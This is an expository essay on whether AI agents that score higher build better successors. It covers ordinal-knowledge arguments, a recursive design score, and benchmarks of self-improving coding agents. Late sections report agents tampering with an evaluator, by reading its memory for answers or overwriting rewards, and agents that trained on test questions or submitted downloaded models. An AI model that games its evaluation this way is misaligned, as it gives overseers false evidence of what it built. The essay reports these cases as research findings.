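The requirement that the parent know its child to be truthful is very demanding, because the parent must know that the child would never assert a mathematical falsehood, however long it ran. Alexander argues that a designer who wants a highly intelligent successor would design it not to believe such falsehoods, but a designer can try to do this without knowing that it has succeeded. For example, a parent that has tested its child on ten thousand problems and found no mistakes has good reason to trust it, but still lacks the knowledge that the theorem requires, so the child may outrank the parent.

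An agent cannot have this knowledge even about itself. Alexander cites results, related to Gödel's, that a truthful machine of this idealised kind cannot know both its own code and its own truthfulness. It can print an exact copy of itself, but it cannot know that the copy is truthful. The copy will still have the same score, so a lineage of copies does not decline.

The requirement to know the code seems easier to meet, since a builder normally has its successor's code and can copy it into another program without understanding it. Randomness in the design does not help the child outrank its parent either. If the parent knows that the child is truthful, but not which of several possible agents it is, Alexander reasons that the parent must know that each possible agent is truthful, and so outranks them all.

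The theorem does not prevent a child from overtaking its parent by learning something after its creation, if nobody passes on to the parent what the child has learned. For example, a child could hear from a mathematician it trusts that some very large ordinal has a valid program, and so score higher than its parent. Alexander replies that at any moment the child has made only finitely many observations, and that one could tell the parent what they were before comparing the two. But this compares the child with a parent that knows more than it did when it built the child. The parent would also have to know that the child was still truthful, and therefore that the mathematician was right.

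Alexander also suggests that "mathematical-knowledge-level" might be a better name for his score, and grants that an agent could be good at solving problems but poor at ordinals. A child may know less than its parent in this sense but be much faster, perform better wherever time is short, and at first seem more capable in practice. Υ can therefore rise along a lineage whose ordinal scores fall. If the builder that always presses left also knew a great deal of mathematics, and the learner it wrote knew none, the learner would score higher in the two button environments and lower on Alexander's scale.

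The theorem also assumes a single parent. If two agents each write part of a child's code and keep that part secret from the other, neither knows the whole code. They may both trust the child because they trust each other, and the child may outrank them both. Alexander compares this to the Knight–Darwin Law in biology, which holds that no line of organisms can continue forever if each has only one parent.

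Collaboration does not always remove the limit. If a single agent created both parents on its own, and could work out from their code what the child's code would be and that the child would be truthful, then by the same reasoning that agent also outranks the child. A child can therefore outrank both its parents and still not outrank the agent that created them.

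## Is designing a successor one of the tasks the measure covers?

Some of the environments that count towards Υ reward an agent for designing another agent, so the measure covers design, although Legg and Hutter, unlike Alexander, did not set out to measure the ability to write programs. But design is only one of infinitely many tasks the measure covers, and an agent can have a higher Υ than another and still be worse at designing agents.

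Good inferred that his ultraintelligent machine would be the better designer because design is one of the activities in which it surpasses people. The same inference for Υ requires showing that design is among the tasks it covers and that a higher score brings better performance at design. Legg and Hutter do not discuss design as a task. The environment, weight argument and recursive score presented below do not come from any published source.

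### An environment that rewards design

The environment works as follows:

1. The agent types a program, one symbol per round, and earns nothing while it types. It finishes with an end mark.
2. The environment treats the text as the code of a new agent, p, and runs p on a fixed list of test environments, each for a fixed number of rounds. In each test, p starts with an empty history.
3. In every round of a test, p has a fixed number of computing steps, say a million, to choose its action. If p takes longer, or if the text is not a valid program, a default action replaces its choice.
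4. The environment averages p's total rewards over the tests, rounds the average to the nearest hundredth and gives it to the builder as a single reward. It gives nothing afterwards.

Suppose the tests are the two button environments described earlier. A builder that types out the learner's code scores 0.95, and one that types out a program that always presses left scores 0.5.

Each step is a finite calculation, so a computer could simulate the environment. The builder can never earn more than 1, because p cannot earn more than 1 in any test. If a test involves chance, such as a coin toss, the builder's reward also depends on chance, but a computer can still calculate the probability of each possible reward, which is all the definition requires. The rounding is needed because Legg and Hutter allow an environment only a finite set of signals.

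The time limit is there because a submitted agent might calculate forever without choosing its first action, and the environment would then never send its next signal. No general method can detect every such program in advance (the halting problem). Legg and Veness had the same difficulty with their randomly generated environments, so they allowed each one 1,000 computing steps per round. About 90 per cent of the programs stayed within that limit.

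Υ does not cover an environment that accepts a program p of any length and gives the exact Υ(p) as a single reward after the end mark, because no computer can simulate that environment. A computer that could simulate it could calculate Υ for every program by submitting each one and reading off the reward, which is impossible. If the length of p is limited, there are finitely many programs, and a table of their scores, rounded to the nearest hundredth, defines a computable environment. But no general procedure can fill in that table, just as none can fill in the table of AIXI's actions.

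The time-limited version can still approximate a general score. Its tests could include thousands of short environments, with the shorter ones weighted more heavily, much like the sample Legg and Veness used to estimate Υ.

Design environments probably have little weight on a simple reference machine. A description of one has to include an interpreter for the programming language, the list of tests and the time limit, so it is much longer than a description of a game with two buttons. The random programs in Legg and Veness's test would almost never include a working interpreter, so we can learn practically nothing about an agent's ability to design from its score on that test.

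Legg and Veness note that a more complex reference machine could resemble the real world, so that each challenge would be as likely in the test as in reality. Designing a successor might have more weight on such a machine, since writing software is a common task in a world full of computers. They chose a very simple machine for their first tests because complex ones are much harder to develop.

### A higher total without better design

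Let w be the share of the total weight that belongs to design environments. An agent's total score is then

Total = (1 − w)·T + w·D

where D is its average score in design environments and T is its average in all others. Suppose that w is 0.1, which is generous, and compare two agents:

| Agent | Other tasks (T) | Design (D) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.74 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.72 |

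A has the higher total, but B is a much better designer. If D stands for building capacity, the proportionality premise implies that A designs about 3 per cent better than B, but A's design score is less than a quarter of B's.

A large enough lead in the total does guarantee better design. If agents X and Y have different totals, the difference is

(1 − w)·(T_X − T_Y) + w·(D_X − D_Y)

All scores lie between 0 and 1, so X's lead on other tasks can contribute at most 1 − w to its overall lead. If X leads by more than that, the rest must come from design, so X is the better designer. If X leads by 1 − w or less, the whole lead may come from other tasks, and X may be no better than Y at design.

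With w at 0.1, X has to lead by more than 0.9, for example by scoring 0.95 against 0.04. A lineage can include only one such step, because its scores lie between 0 and 1. For the guarantee to cover all 49 generations in the earlier example, 49 leads of more than 1 − w would have to fit in that range, so design would need about 98 per cent of the weight.

So the proportionality premise does not follow from the fact that Υ covers design. It may still be true of the agents that people or machines actually build. An agent that learns quickly in most environments may also learn quickly to program, in which case agents like A would be rare. But showing this would take evidence about the particular agents that get built.

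Legg and Hutter's own examples include agents for which it fails. After describing simple agents that record past rewards, they add one that also plans two rounds ahead, and they illustrate the benefit with a playground slide. An agent that rests at the bottom earns a little each round. Climbing earns nothing in that round, but sliding down in the next earns several times as much as two rounds of rest. The planner therefore climbs, while an agent that considers only the next reward stays at the bottom except for an occasional random climb.

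Each agent in the series has a higher Υ than the one before, and Legg and Hutter note that one can continue the series with agents that remember more and plan further. The design environment is like a slide with a very long climb. An agent that needs a thousand symbols to write a good program earns nothing until it writes the end mark, so it has no reason to start if it plans only ten rounds ahead. Υ can therefore rise across many such agents without any of them being a useful designer.

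Good's version avoids the problem because his machine is better than people at every intellectual activity, not just better in total. If design is one of those activities, the machine is better at it, however little weight design has in the total. By this standard, A does not surpass B. But the standard can only apply to a limited list, such as the activities people pursue, because no agent surpasses another in every computable environment.

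Even then, Good's definition supports only one step, since it does not guarantee that the machine's successor will be an even better designer. Chalmers drops the word "all" when he restates Good's idea, writing that a machine more intelligent than humans "will be better than humans at designing machines". With an overall measure of intelligence, a more intelligent machine is not by definition a better designer, so he needs proportionality as a separate premise.

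### Scoring successors on their successors

The tests in a design environment could themselves include design. The score of p would then depend partly on the agent that p designs, whose score would depend on the agent it designs, and so on. This looks circular. Suppose that each agent builds one successor and that its score is

S(π) = (1 − w)·T(π) + w·S(child of π)

where T is again the score on other tasks. S appears on both sides, so it is not obvious that the equation defines anything.

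For a lineage π₀, π₁, π₂ and so on, replacing S(π₁) by its own definition gives

S(π₀) = (1 − w)·T(π₀) + (1 − w)·w·T(π₁) + w²·S(π₂)

After n replacements, the only remaining S term is wⁿ·S(πₙ). If w is below 1 and the scores are bounded, meaning that they all stay below some fixed size, this term shrinks to zero as n grows. What remains is

S(π₀) = (1 − w)·[T(π₀) + w·T(π₁) + w²·T(π₂) + …]

This discounted sum of the whole lineage's scores on other tasks is the only bounded solution, because it satisfies the original equation and the replacements show that any bounded solution must equal it. The weights add up to 1, so S also lies between 0 and 1. If an agent builds nothing, we can set its missing child's score to 0, and the agent loses the share w.

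Both conditions are necessary. If w is 1, every agent has the same score as its child, but the equation doesn't determine that score. If scores can be unbounded, adding 1 to the score of π₀, 1/w to that of π₁, 1/w² to that of π₂ and so on gives another solution.

The choice of w can reverse a ranking. Suppose, as before, that A scores 0.8 on other tasks and B scores 0.7. Suppose also that A's descendants all score 0.2 on those tasks and B's all score 0.9. With w at 0.1, S is 0.74 for A and 0.72 for B. With w at 0.9, it is 0.26 for A and 0.88 for B. They tie when w is 1/8.

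When w is small, distant generations count for almost nothing. At 0.1, an agent's own performance makes up 90 per cent of the weight, its child's 9 per cent and that of all later descendants 1 per cent. At 0.9, the first ten agents in the lineage make up only about 65 per cent. S therefore has the same weakness that led Legg and Hutter to reject a fixed discount on later rewards, but across generations instead of rounds.

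S is easier to approximate than Υ. If an environment follows the lineage for n generations and ignores the rest, the error is at most wⁿ. Keeping the error to 0.001 or less requires three generations when w is 0.1 and 66 when w is 0.9. If the tests are finite and every agent has a time limit for choosing actions and for typing its successor, the calculation is finite, so Υ also covers environments that reward an agent for starting a good lineage.

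### Tests in which agents train models

Researchers have built practical versions of the design environment. In *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents a small base model, which has learned only to continue text, and asked them to train it to do well on a named benchmark. This stage of development is called post-training. Each agent had ten hours, one graphics processor and internet access, and its score was the trained model's score on the benchmark.

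The best agent, which used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2 per cent over four base models and seven benchmarks. The base models themselves averaged 7.5 per cent when given only the question and 18.1 per cent with worked examples in the prompt. The developers' own post-trained versions averaged 51.1 per cent. But one agent beat a developer on a narrow target, training Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89 per cent on a test of calling software functions, compared with 67 per cent for Google's own version. Google had aimed for a generally useful model, whereas the agent had to improve only one skill. A builder can therefore score well in a design environment with a narrow list of tests by producing something as specialised as Deep Blue.

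Researchers have since tried to improve building ability separately from other abilities. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes several systems that raised results on PostTrainBench by organising the agent's work, for example into explicit steps for planning, data preparation and evaluation. RSI-Dojo generates post-training tasks so that a model can learn post-training from records of agents doing those tasks. If this succeeds, an agent's D could rise a lot while its T hardly changes.

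In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) set a broader task and found that the ranking of builders depends on the tests. Ten models from different companies each post-trained the same 30-billion-parameter base model from NVIDIA. Each had up to six days and 1,000 processor-hours, with no target benchmark. The researchers then tested the resulting models on 20 benchmarks and asked people to compare pairs of answers without knowing which models had written them.

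OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra trained the best model, which closed a median of 76 per cent of the gap between the base model and NVIDIA's own assistant on 12 benchmarks. People rated it level with that assistant after an adjustment for the length and formatting of answers. Across all ten models, benchmark progress and human ratings had a rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean the same order. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 trained the model with the highest score on a mathematics competition, 66.7 per cent against 21.7 for NVIDIA's assistant, but people ranked that model eighth of the ten. Its long reasoning helped in mathematics but sometimes used up the space for an answer.

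In a second stage, each builder received the votes on its model and had three more days to improve it. Eight of the ten narrowed the gap to NVIDIA's assistant in the human ratings, but the median gain on the benchmarks was only 2 per cent of the gap. Anyone claiming that a builder produced a better successor therefore has to specify the tests, just as anyone making a claim about Υ has to specify the reference machine.

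*Singularity-Bench* (Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on six parts of AI development. Agents had to train a language model from scratch, prepare a model for a fixed course of reinforcement learning, and use reinforcement learning to train a coding agent. They also had to write software that runs a very large model, manage a cluster of 16 processors that serves 28 models, and build a harness, the software that gives a model its instructions, tools and memory. The researchers compared each result with that of an established system built by people and running on the same hardware. Their index is the average ratio of the agent's result to the human result across the six tasks, with a failed task counted as 0.

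Claude Opus 5.5, using Anthropic's Claude Code harness, had an index of 1.25. It beat the human system on five tasks and roughly matched it on the sixth. The other ten agents averaged 0.60. Zhou and colleagues suggest that Opus 5.5 "may have the skills needed to reach the singularity", though they concede that their tasks are smaller than real self-improvement would require. The index depends heavily on one task. On preparing a model for reinforcement learning, Opus 5.5 scored 1.82 times the human result, while its average on the other five tasks is about 1.14. The harness it built beat Claude Code by fixing one more software bug.

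Even among building tasks, an agent with a higher overall index can still do worse on a particular task. Claude Opus 5 had an index of 0.80, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, working in OpenAI's Codex harness, had 0.70. But on the cluster management task, DeepSeek scored 0.469, the human system 0.460, and Opus 5 0.318.

The results also show how difficult it is to measure the best system that an agent can build. Zhou and colleagues repeated the task of running a large model, varying how much Opus 5.5 reasons. Opus 5.5 beat the human system at the medium setting and the two highest settings, but not at the settings named low and high. The runs below the maximum setting ended before the time was up, and those that stopped earlier did worse. The harness also matters. GLM 5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had an index of 0.66 in Claude Code and 0.37 in Codex. Formally, these are two agents,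 because the harness helps determine the policy.

Success at these tasks may not require new methods. When Opus 5.5 trained a language model from scratch, it did better than the human recipe with about half the computation, mainly by choosing a smaller model, a different known optimiser and a better training schedule. *AI4AI-Bench* (2026) instead asked agents to improve the training algorithms in ten research projects. On a scale where the existing algorithm scores 0.1 and the best possible result scores 1, the average was 0.166, and the best of six systems scored 0.250. Of the 263 submissions that changed anything, 141 did not change how the model learns. Agents were much more likely to change this when they reasoned more, but the average at the highest reasoning setting was still only 0.196. The two benchmarks tested different systems, so the gap between their results may partly reflect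 differences between the agents. But a long lineage would presumably exhaust the gains from known methods, and its later members would then need to be able to improve the training algorithms themselves, which is the ability *AI4AI-Bench* tests.

Practical tests also lack a protection that the constructed environment has by definition, which is that the submitted program cannot change the rule that sets the reward. A real evaluator runs the agent's code on machines where that code may interfere with the evaluation. Zhou and colleagues instructed AI models to attack Harbor, a widely used evaluation framework. In one successful attack, the submitted program searched the evaluator's memory for the correct answers while it was supposed to be generating text. In another, a hidden process overwrote the reward after grading. The researchers added five safeguards, which stopped every attack they tried.

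Agents sometimes cheat without such instructions. Rank and colleagues found that some agents trained on the test questions or submitted a finished model they had downloaded. When an AI judge detected this, the agent received the base model's score. Undetected cheating would give a builder a high score for a successor that was no better.

### Agents that build their own successors

In most of these tests, a strong system trains a much weaker one. In Singularity-Bench, for example, the language models that agents trained from scratch had at most a few billion parameters. Such a test can compare builders, but it does not show that any of them can build something better than itself, as Chalmers's argument requires.

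In *RSI-Env*, Qu, Fan and colleagues (2026) let a system modify itself. They started with the model Qwen3.8-27B in a minimal harness with one tool for running commands and another for summarising its history. The agent that makes the changes, called the Improver, may rewrite the harness, create training data, choose training methods and retrain the model. It cannot alter the final evaluation, the record of versions or the controller, which checks that each proposed version loads and runs but not that it is better. In the "Self" runs, the accepted version becomes the Improver for the next round. In the "Teacher" runs, GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-6 Astra is the Improver in every round and stays unchanged.

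The experiments have three settings:

- In Open-General, the Improver decides what to improve.
- In Capability-Directed, it receives a broad goal, which is reasoning, knowledge or "agentic" skill, meaning the use of tools to complete tasks.
- In Benchmark-Guided, it receives a named benchmark and can get feedback on its results there.

Every run had up to ten rounds of three hours each. Qu and colleagues then tested the final system on four benchmarks: GPQA Diamond for science questions, AIME 2026 for competition mathematics, Terminal-Bench 2.1 for computer tasks and SimpleQA for factual questions. These results were not used to decide which versions to accept.

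The Self runs usually improved on their targets. With no stated direction, Self raised its GPQA score from 65.2 to 73.2 per cent by changing only the harness. With the goal of better knowledge, it raised SimpleQA from 82 to 88 per cent. But most runs also lost ground somewhere. The published scores allow a simple total, the unweighted average of the four benchmarks, which is 53.2 for the starting system:

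| Goal | Self | GPT-5.6 Sol as Teacher | GPT-6 Astra as Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| None stated | 54.0 | 46.8 | 55.4 |
| Reasoning | 52.3 | 50.9 | 51.0 |
| Agentic skill | 58.7 | 50.1 | 52.8 |
| Knowledge | 53.3 | 52.5 | 51.5 |

Seven of the eight Teacher runs lowered the system's average, although both Teachers are much stronger models than Qwen3.8-27B. Qu and colleagues conclude that "stronger models are not consistently better improvers". This matches the pattern of agents A and B, where the agent with the higher general score builds the worse successor.

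The evidence is weak, however. Sol used little more than an hour of its 30 hours and Astra used between four and seven, while Self used at least 24, so the Teachers may have been less persistent rather than less able. Neither Teacher's final systems included a retrained model. The benchmarks are also small. AIME has 30 problems, and each system tried them three times, so the 3.3-point rise in the Open-General Self run is three more correct answers out of 90. Most of the gain in Self's best average, 58.7, came from AIME.

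Giving Self a target benchmark did not always help. With feedback from the relevant benchmark, its AIME score rose from 53.3 to 60 per cent, and the share of Terminal-Bench tasks it solved in at least one of three attempts rose from 12.4 to 18 per cent. But its SimpleQA score fell from 82 to 65.6 per cent when SimpleQA was the target. The controller does not test ability, so a worse version can take over and direct the next round.

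In the knowledge run, the original system built a successor, which then built its own, and each was better than its builder when judged on SimpleQA alone. The original system rewrote its harness, and the SimpleQA score rose from 82 to 85 per cent. The new version then wrote 48 training examples and retrained the model on them, which raised the score to 88. Over the whole run, however, the GPQA score fell from 65.2 to 53 per cent, and the average of the four benchmarks ended within 0.1 points of where it began.

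## Does an agent's own score predict how good its descendants will be?

In the experiments that allow a comparison, an agent's own score only weakly predicts how good its descendants will be. In these experiments, coding agents, which are AI systems that write and edit software, produce modified versions of themselves, and researchers test the versions on a common benchmark. The RSI-Env runs followed one line of versions at a time, but these experiments grow a family tree, so researchers can compare the descendants of high-scoring and low-scoring parents.

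### Self-editing by trial instead of proof

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine rewrites its code only after proving that the rewrite will help. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) dropped the proof and tested each rewrite instead. Each agent in their system, the DGM, is a language model with a harness written in Python. The model never changes, but an agent can rewrite its own harness. The first agent has only two tools, one that runs commands and one that views, creates or overwrites whole files. The system then repeats a loop:

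1. An archive holds every working agent made so far. At the start, it holds only the first agent.
2. The system draws a parent from the archive at random, favouring agents with high scores and few children.
3. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task that the parent failed and describes one general improvement to the parent's code.
4. The parent makes this improvement to a copy of its own code, and the result is its child.
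5. The system tests the child on ten benchmark tasks. If the child can still edit code, it joins the archive and may go on to further tests. The system discards the rest.

The chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) · 1/(1 + n)

where α is the share of tasks the agent solves and n is the number of its working children. A childless agent that solves half its tasks has a weight of 0.5, and a childless agent that solves a fifth has a weight of 0.047. The first is about ten times as likely to become a parent, but after nine working children its weight falls to 0.05.

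The rule therefore relies partly on scores. Zhang, Hu and colleagues assume that an agent with a higher coding score is also better at modifying itself, because self-modification is a coding task. This assumption resembles the proportionality premise with programming ability in place of Υ, a substitution that Chalmers allows.

They ran 80 iterations on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified asks agents to fix reported problems in real Python projects, and Polyglot sets programming exercises in several languages. The first agent solved 20 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks and 14 per cent of a Polyglot sample. The best agent in the full system solved 50 and 38 per cent. The researchers also ran versions with one part of the loop changed:

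| Version of the loop | Best SWE-bench score (%) | Best Polyglot score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| The first agent makes every edit | 39.0 | 28.0 |
| The highest-scoring agent is always the parent | 39.7 | 30.0 |
| The latest working agent is always the parent | 23.0 | 14.0 |

Scores were 11 points lower on SWE-bench and 10 points lower on Polyglot when the first agent made every edit. This is evidence for claim 4 of the restated premise, that later agents can also build better successors, because the scores should not have dropped if later agents were no better at building than the first. Three full runs on Polyglot averaged 40.7 per cent with a standard deviation of 2.3, so the 10-point gap there is probably not due to chance. The evidence from SWE-bench is weaker because a single run of the full system took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, which made repeat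 runs difficult.

The full system also produced a larger share of new agents that could still edit code, at 51.3 per cent on SWE-bench compared with 32.5 per cent when the first agent made every edit. Self-editing alone does not explain the difference, because the share was also 32.5 per cent when agents edited themselves but the latest working agent was always the parent.

A search that always chose the highest-scoring parent did about ten points worse on SWE-bench than the full system, which suggests that an agent's score is an imperfect guide to how good its descendants will be. This evidence is indirect, because a search may benefit from trying varied parents even when scores are informative.

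In the family tree of the SWE-bench run, two ancestors of the best agent, created at iterations 4 and 56, scored below their parents. Neither step brought the gain that claims 2 and 3 require. A lineage can therefore improve overall without improving at every generation, and a builder that rejected every lower-scoring child would have missed this lineage.

### Scoring an agent by its clade

Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, compared agents' scores with those of their descendants directly. They argue that a high-scoring agent may have descendants that stagnate, while a lower-scoring one may found a line that keeps improving. Their measure of an agent's potential uses the clade, a term from the biologist Julian Huxley for an ancestor together with all its descendants. The clade metaproductivity, or CMP, of an agent a is

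CMP(a) = E[max U(a′)]

Here U(a′) is the share of benchmark tasks that agent a′ solves, and the maximum covers every agent in a's clade when the search ends. E is the average over the ways the search might go if a makes the next child. This version of the formula assumes that the search identifies the best agent at the end. The general version uses whichever agent the search selects.

CMP is related to building capacity, Υ′, but Υ′ covers only the next generation, while CMP covers the agent itself and all later generations. CMP also settles what Υ′ left open. The remaining budget sets the number of attempts, the search procedure determines how results are compared, and an average replaces a required probability of success. The same agent therefore has a different CMP under a larger budget or another search procedure.

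In the earlier example, a search guided by scores would continue from agent C, even though C can't build anything better than itself. If D reliably builds the best agent it can, a search guided by CMP would continue from D.

Wang and colleagues prove that, under restrictive assumptions, someone who knew every agent's true CMP could make the Gödel machine's decisions. They assume that only the final agent's score matters, tests do not affect one another, proofs use no resources, and each self-edit uses one unit of a known budget. The machine chooses whether a parent or its child will make the next child. It can never go back to an earlier agent, so every agent it can still reach is in the clade of the one it chooses. It should therefore choose whichever of the two has the higher CMP. The original Gödel machine has a harder problem, because it runs only once and its search for proofs takes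 time.

True CMP depends on descendants that do not yet exist, so the Huxley–Gödel Machine (HGM) estimates it as the number of tests the whole clade has passed divided by the number it has taken. Suppose agent P has passed 12 of 20 tests and its descendants 14 of 40, while agent Q has passed 10 of 20 and its descendants 30 of 40. P's own score is higher than Q's, 0.6 against 0.5, but its estimated CMP is lower, 26/60 (0.43) against 40/60 (0.67).

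The HGM chooses a parent by Thompson sampling. For each agent, it draws a random number from a distribution centred near the estimate for that agent, and it picks the agent with the highest draw. The distribution narrows as tests accumulate, so agents with few tests still have a chance of being picked. The estimate is an average, whereas CMP depends on the best agent, so the HGM gives more tests to agents that have done well, which increases their influence on the average. It also separates testing from building. After N tests, it makes a new agent only if the tree has at most N^0.6 agents, which allows about 55 agents after 800 tests.

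### How well scores predicted descendants

After each run, Wang and colleagues compared the prediction for each agent with the best pass rate among its descendants. For two of the systems, the prediction was simply the agent's own score. These were the DGM and SICA, a self-improving coding agent that always edits the highest-scoring version so far. For the HGM, it was the pass rate of the clade without the agent's own tests and without the branch that contained the best descendant, since including that branch would have given away the answer. The correlations were as follows, where 1 means a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 means none:

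| System and predictor | SWE-bench sample, weighted | SWE-bench sample, unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Polyglot, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICA, own score | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.274 | 0.274 |
| DGM, own score | 0.285 | 0.406 | 0.383 | 0.357 |
| HGM, rest of clade | 0.778 | 0.512 | 0.626 | 0.873 |

The weighted figures give more influence to predictions based on more tests. A correlation between 0.27 and 0.44 means that an agent's own score accounts for about 7 to 19 per cent of the variation in its best descendant's score. This gives some support to the idea that better agents tend to be better builders, but it falls far short of strict tracking, which allows no exceptions.

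However, the correlations may exaggerate the mismatch. All the descendants of a child are also descendants of its parent, so a parent's best descendant is always at least as good as its child's. The first agent is an ancestor of every other agent, so it always has the highest value in the tree, even if its own score is the lowest. This lowers the correlation between agents' scores and the quality of their descendants, even if higher-scoring agents are better builders. A fairer test would give agents with different scores the same number of attempts to build. Noise in the scores also weakens any correlation. Each row of the table comes from a different run with different agents.

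The clade estimate's advantage is also uncertain. On the SWE-bench sample, its unweighted correlation is only slightly higher than SICA's. The estimate also requires an agent to have descendants, so it cannot identify a good builder in advance.

Using the estimate to guide the search did produce better agents. From the same starting agent and with up to 800 tests, the results were:

| System | SWE-bench sample (%) | Polyglot (%) |
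|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0 | 20.3 |
| SICA | 50.0 | 25.4 |
| DGM | 53.3 | 27.1 |
| HGM | 56.7 | 30.5 |

The HGM's lead over the DGM on the SWE-bench sample is two tasks out of 60. SICA ran into repeated errors on the sample after 360 tests, when its prompts became too long for the model. The HGM used 517 hours of processor time there, compared with 1,231 for the DGM, but part of the difference comes from running edits and tests in parallel, not from choosing better parents. Others have since adopted CMP. The University of Cambridge's *who evaluates the evaluator* (2026) describes a system that uses it to select agents and tests them in several roles.

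### Passing on a better improver

In the DGM, a fixed procedure, designed by people, decides what an agent should improve. The system also depends on the overlap between coding and self-modification. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hyperagents* that getting better at writing poetry would not necessarily make an agent better at editing its own code.

A hyperagent is one program with two parts, a task agent that does the job and a meta agent that edits the whole program, including itself. A child inherits any change its parent made to the meta agent. That change may improve later agents, make them worse, or have no effect on their quality, so one has to test the agents that the changed meta agent produces.

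One test is to prevent the meta agent from changing. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues used two tasks. In paper review, the agent predicts whether a conference accepted a research paper. In robotics, it writes a reward function for training a simulated four-legged robot. They ran each version five times for 100 iterations, and the median scores on tasks kept aside for the final test were:

| Version | Paper review | Robotics |
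|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Editable meta agent | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Fixed meta agent | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| DGM adapted by hand to each task | 0.590 | 0.348 |

The editable version beat the fixed one on both tasks. The first agent scored zero in paper review because it failed to give its answers in the required format, so some of the later gain comes from correcting the format rather than from judging papers better. The difference between the editable version and the adapted DGM was not statistically significant. On Polyglot, the editable version scored 34 per cent on the sample and the original DGM scored 38, so making the improver editable brought no visible advantage on this coding task.

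The second test measures more directly how well an agent builds other agents. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues define improvement@k as the gain in test score from a starting task agent to the best of up to k task agents that a meta agent generates. They select the best one on separate validation tasks. The meta agent stays fixed during the test, so the result reflects its ability to build task agents, not to improve itself. Improvement@k is close to a measure of Υ′ with a specified number of attempts and selection method.

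They set k to 50 and chose a new task, grading solutions to olympiad-level mathematics problems. The original meta agent produced a median gain of zero. The researchers then tried the agent from each adapted DGM run whose descendants had improved on it most, giving less weight to gains in later generations. These agents also achieved little. Hyperagents that had developed on paper review and robotics produced substantial gains, nearly all of which came from the transferred meta agent, not the transferred task agent. These hyperagents had acquired features such as a persistent memory and a record of how earlier versions performed.

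This is better evidence for claim 4 than a rise in scores, because it shows that building capacity increased and carried over to another task. But it covers only one new task, and the starting agent again scored zero because of its output format. A meta agent that had learned little more than how to correct formats would still show a gain. The gains also need not grow from one generation to the next. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues write that their results do not yet establish "unbounded or self-accelerating improvement".

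### Better information for the parent

The quality of a child also depends on what its parent knows when editing. In the DGM and HGM, a parent works from the record of a single failed task. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) added two other kinds of edit, one in which the parent compares its own attempts at two different tasks and one in which it compares its attempt at a task with an attempt at the same task by an agent from another lineage.

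They explain the benefit with a simple model. An agent has L features, of which d are wrong, and it can solve a task only if the k features the task requires are all right. Its chance of solving a random task is

((L − d)/L)^k

With 100 features, 20 of them wrong, and 5 required per task, the chance that all five are correct is 33 per cent. With only 10 wrong, it rises to 59 per cent. After one failure, the agent knows only that at least one of five features is wrong. If a second failure has the same cause and the two tasks share only two features, the fault must be in one of those two, so a repair is more likely to succeed. Liu and colleagues prove that comparing failures improves the chance of a repair in this model, provided the comparison is sound. In real software, though, two failures may have unrelated causes.

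They used all three kinds of edit to raise the Polyglot score of the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B from 50.8 to 93.3 per cent, changing only the harness. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro in the same harness, the score was 96.9 per cent. The result is relevant to claim 2 because a builder's resources can include an archive of other agents' attempts.

CMP is also harder to use when agents learn from other lineages. When an agent borrows a method from another lineage, its child still joins the agent's own branch of the tree, so the agent's ancestors get credit for an ability that came partly from elsewhere.

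A parent can also benefit from a forecast. *Predict Before You Modify* (Xie, Xu and Jiang, 2026) added a forecasting program to hyperagents. The program uses a language model to predict how a proposed edit would affect the result on each task. If the predicted total, corrected for past bias, is below the parent's score, the parent sees the forecast and may revise the edit once. The system tests the child whatever the forecast. At regular intervals, a meta agent rewrites the forecasting program, and the new version replaces the old one only if it forecasts later edits better.

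On Polyglot, agents from these runs had a median gain of 13.25 percentage points on 166 tasks not used in the search, from the starting agent's 16.3 per cent to about 29.5 per cent. Ordinary hyperagents gained 5.4 points. Xie and colleagues also averaged the best score so far over 40 generations. This average was 0.306 with forecasts and 0.210 without, a difference of 46 per cent. When they gave both methods the same total budget of tokens, the units of text that a model processes, the advantage was 10.9 per cent, so much of the original advantage reflects additional computation.

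Rewritten forecasting programs predicted better than the versions then in use in 19 of 28 comparisons, where chance would give about 14. The program can thus learn to predict how well a child will perform from the details of an edit and the parent's results on individual tasks, which contain more information than the parent's total score. But it predicts only one generation ahead, so it can help an agent build a better child, as claim 2 requires, without showing whether that child will build good children of its own.

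### Lucky winners and fixed models

All these systems report the best of many agents, whose score is partly luck. Suppose 80 agents each attempt 60 tasks, with an independent 40 per cent chance of solving each one. The highest score would average about 55 per cent, even though all the agents are equally good. Luck plays a smaller part in practice because agents almost always solve some tasks and almost never solve others. The DGM also retests its leading SWE-bench agents on 140 more tasks.

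Tests on other tasks give a better estimate of the true gain:

| System | Tasks used in the search | Other test | Gain in the search (points) | Gain in the other test (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGM | Polyglot sample | Full Polyglot | 24.0 | 16.5 |
| Hyperagents | Polyglot sample | Full Polyglot | 20.0 | 18.3 |
| HGM | SWE-bench Verified | Unseen tasks from SWE-bench Lite | 8.2 | 5.3 |

The gains are smaller in every case but still substantial. The HGM figures come from a longer search with 8,000 tests. Its best agent solved 40.1 per cent of the unseen tasks, about the same as the 39.6 per cent solved by SWE-agent, a leading human-designed system, with the same model.

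Agents may also learn the particular tests. In the DGM, o1 sees the official tests for a failed task when it suggests an improvement. Zhang, Hu and colleagues inspected the agents' changes and found no sign that any had memorised the answers.

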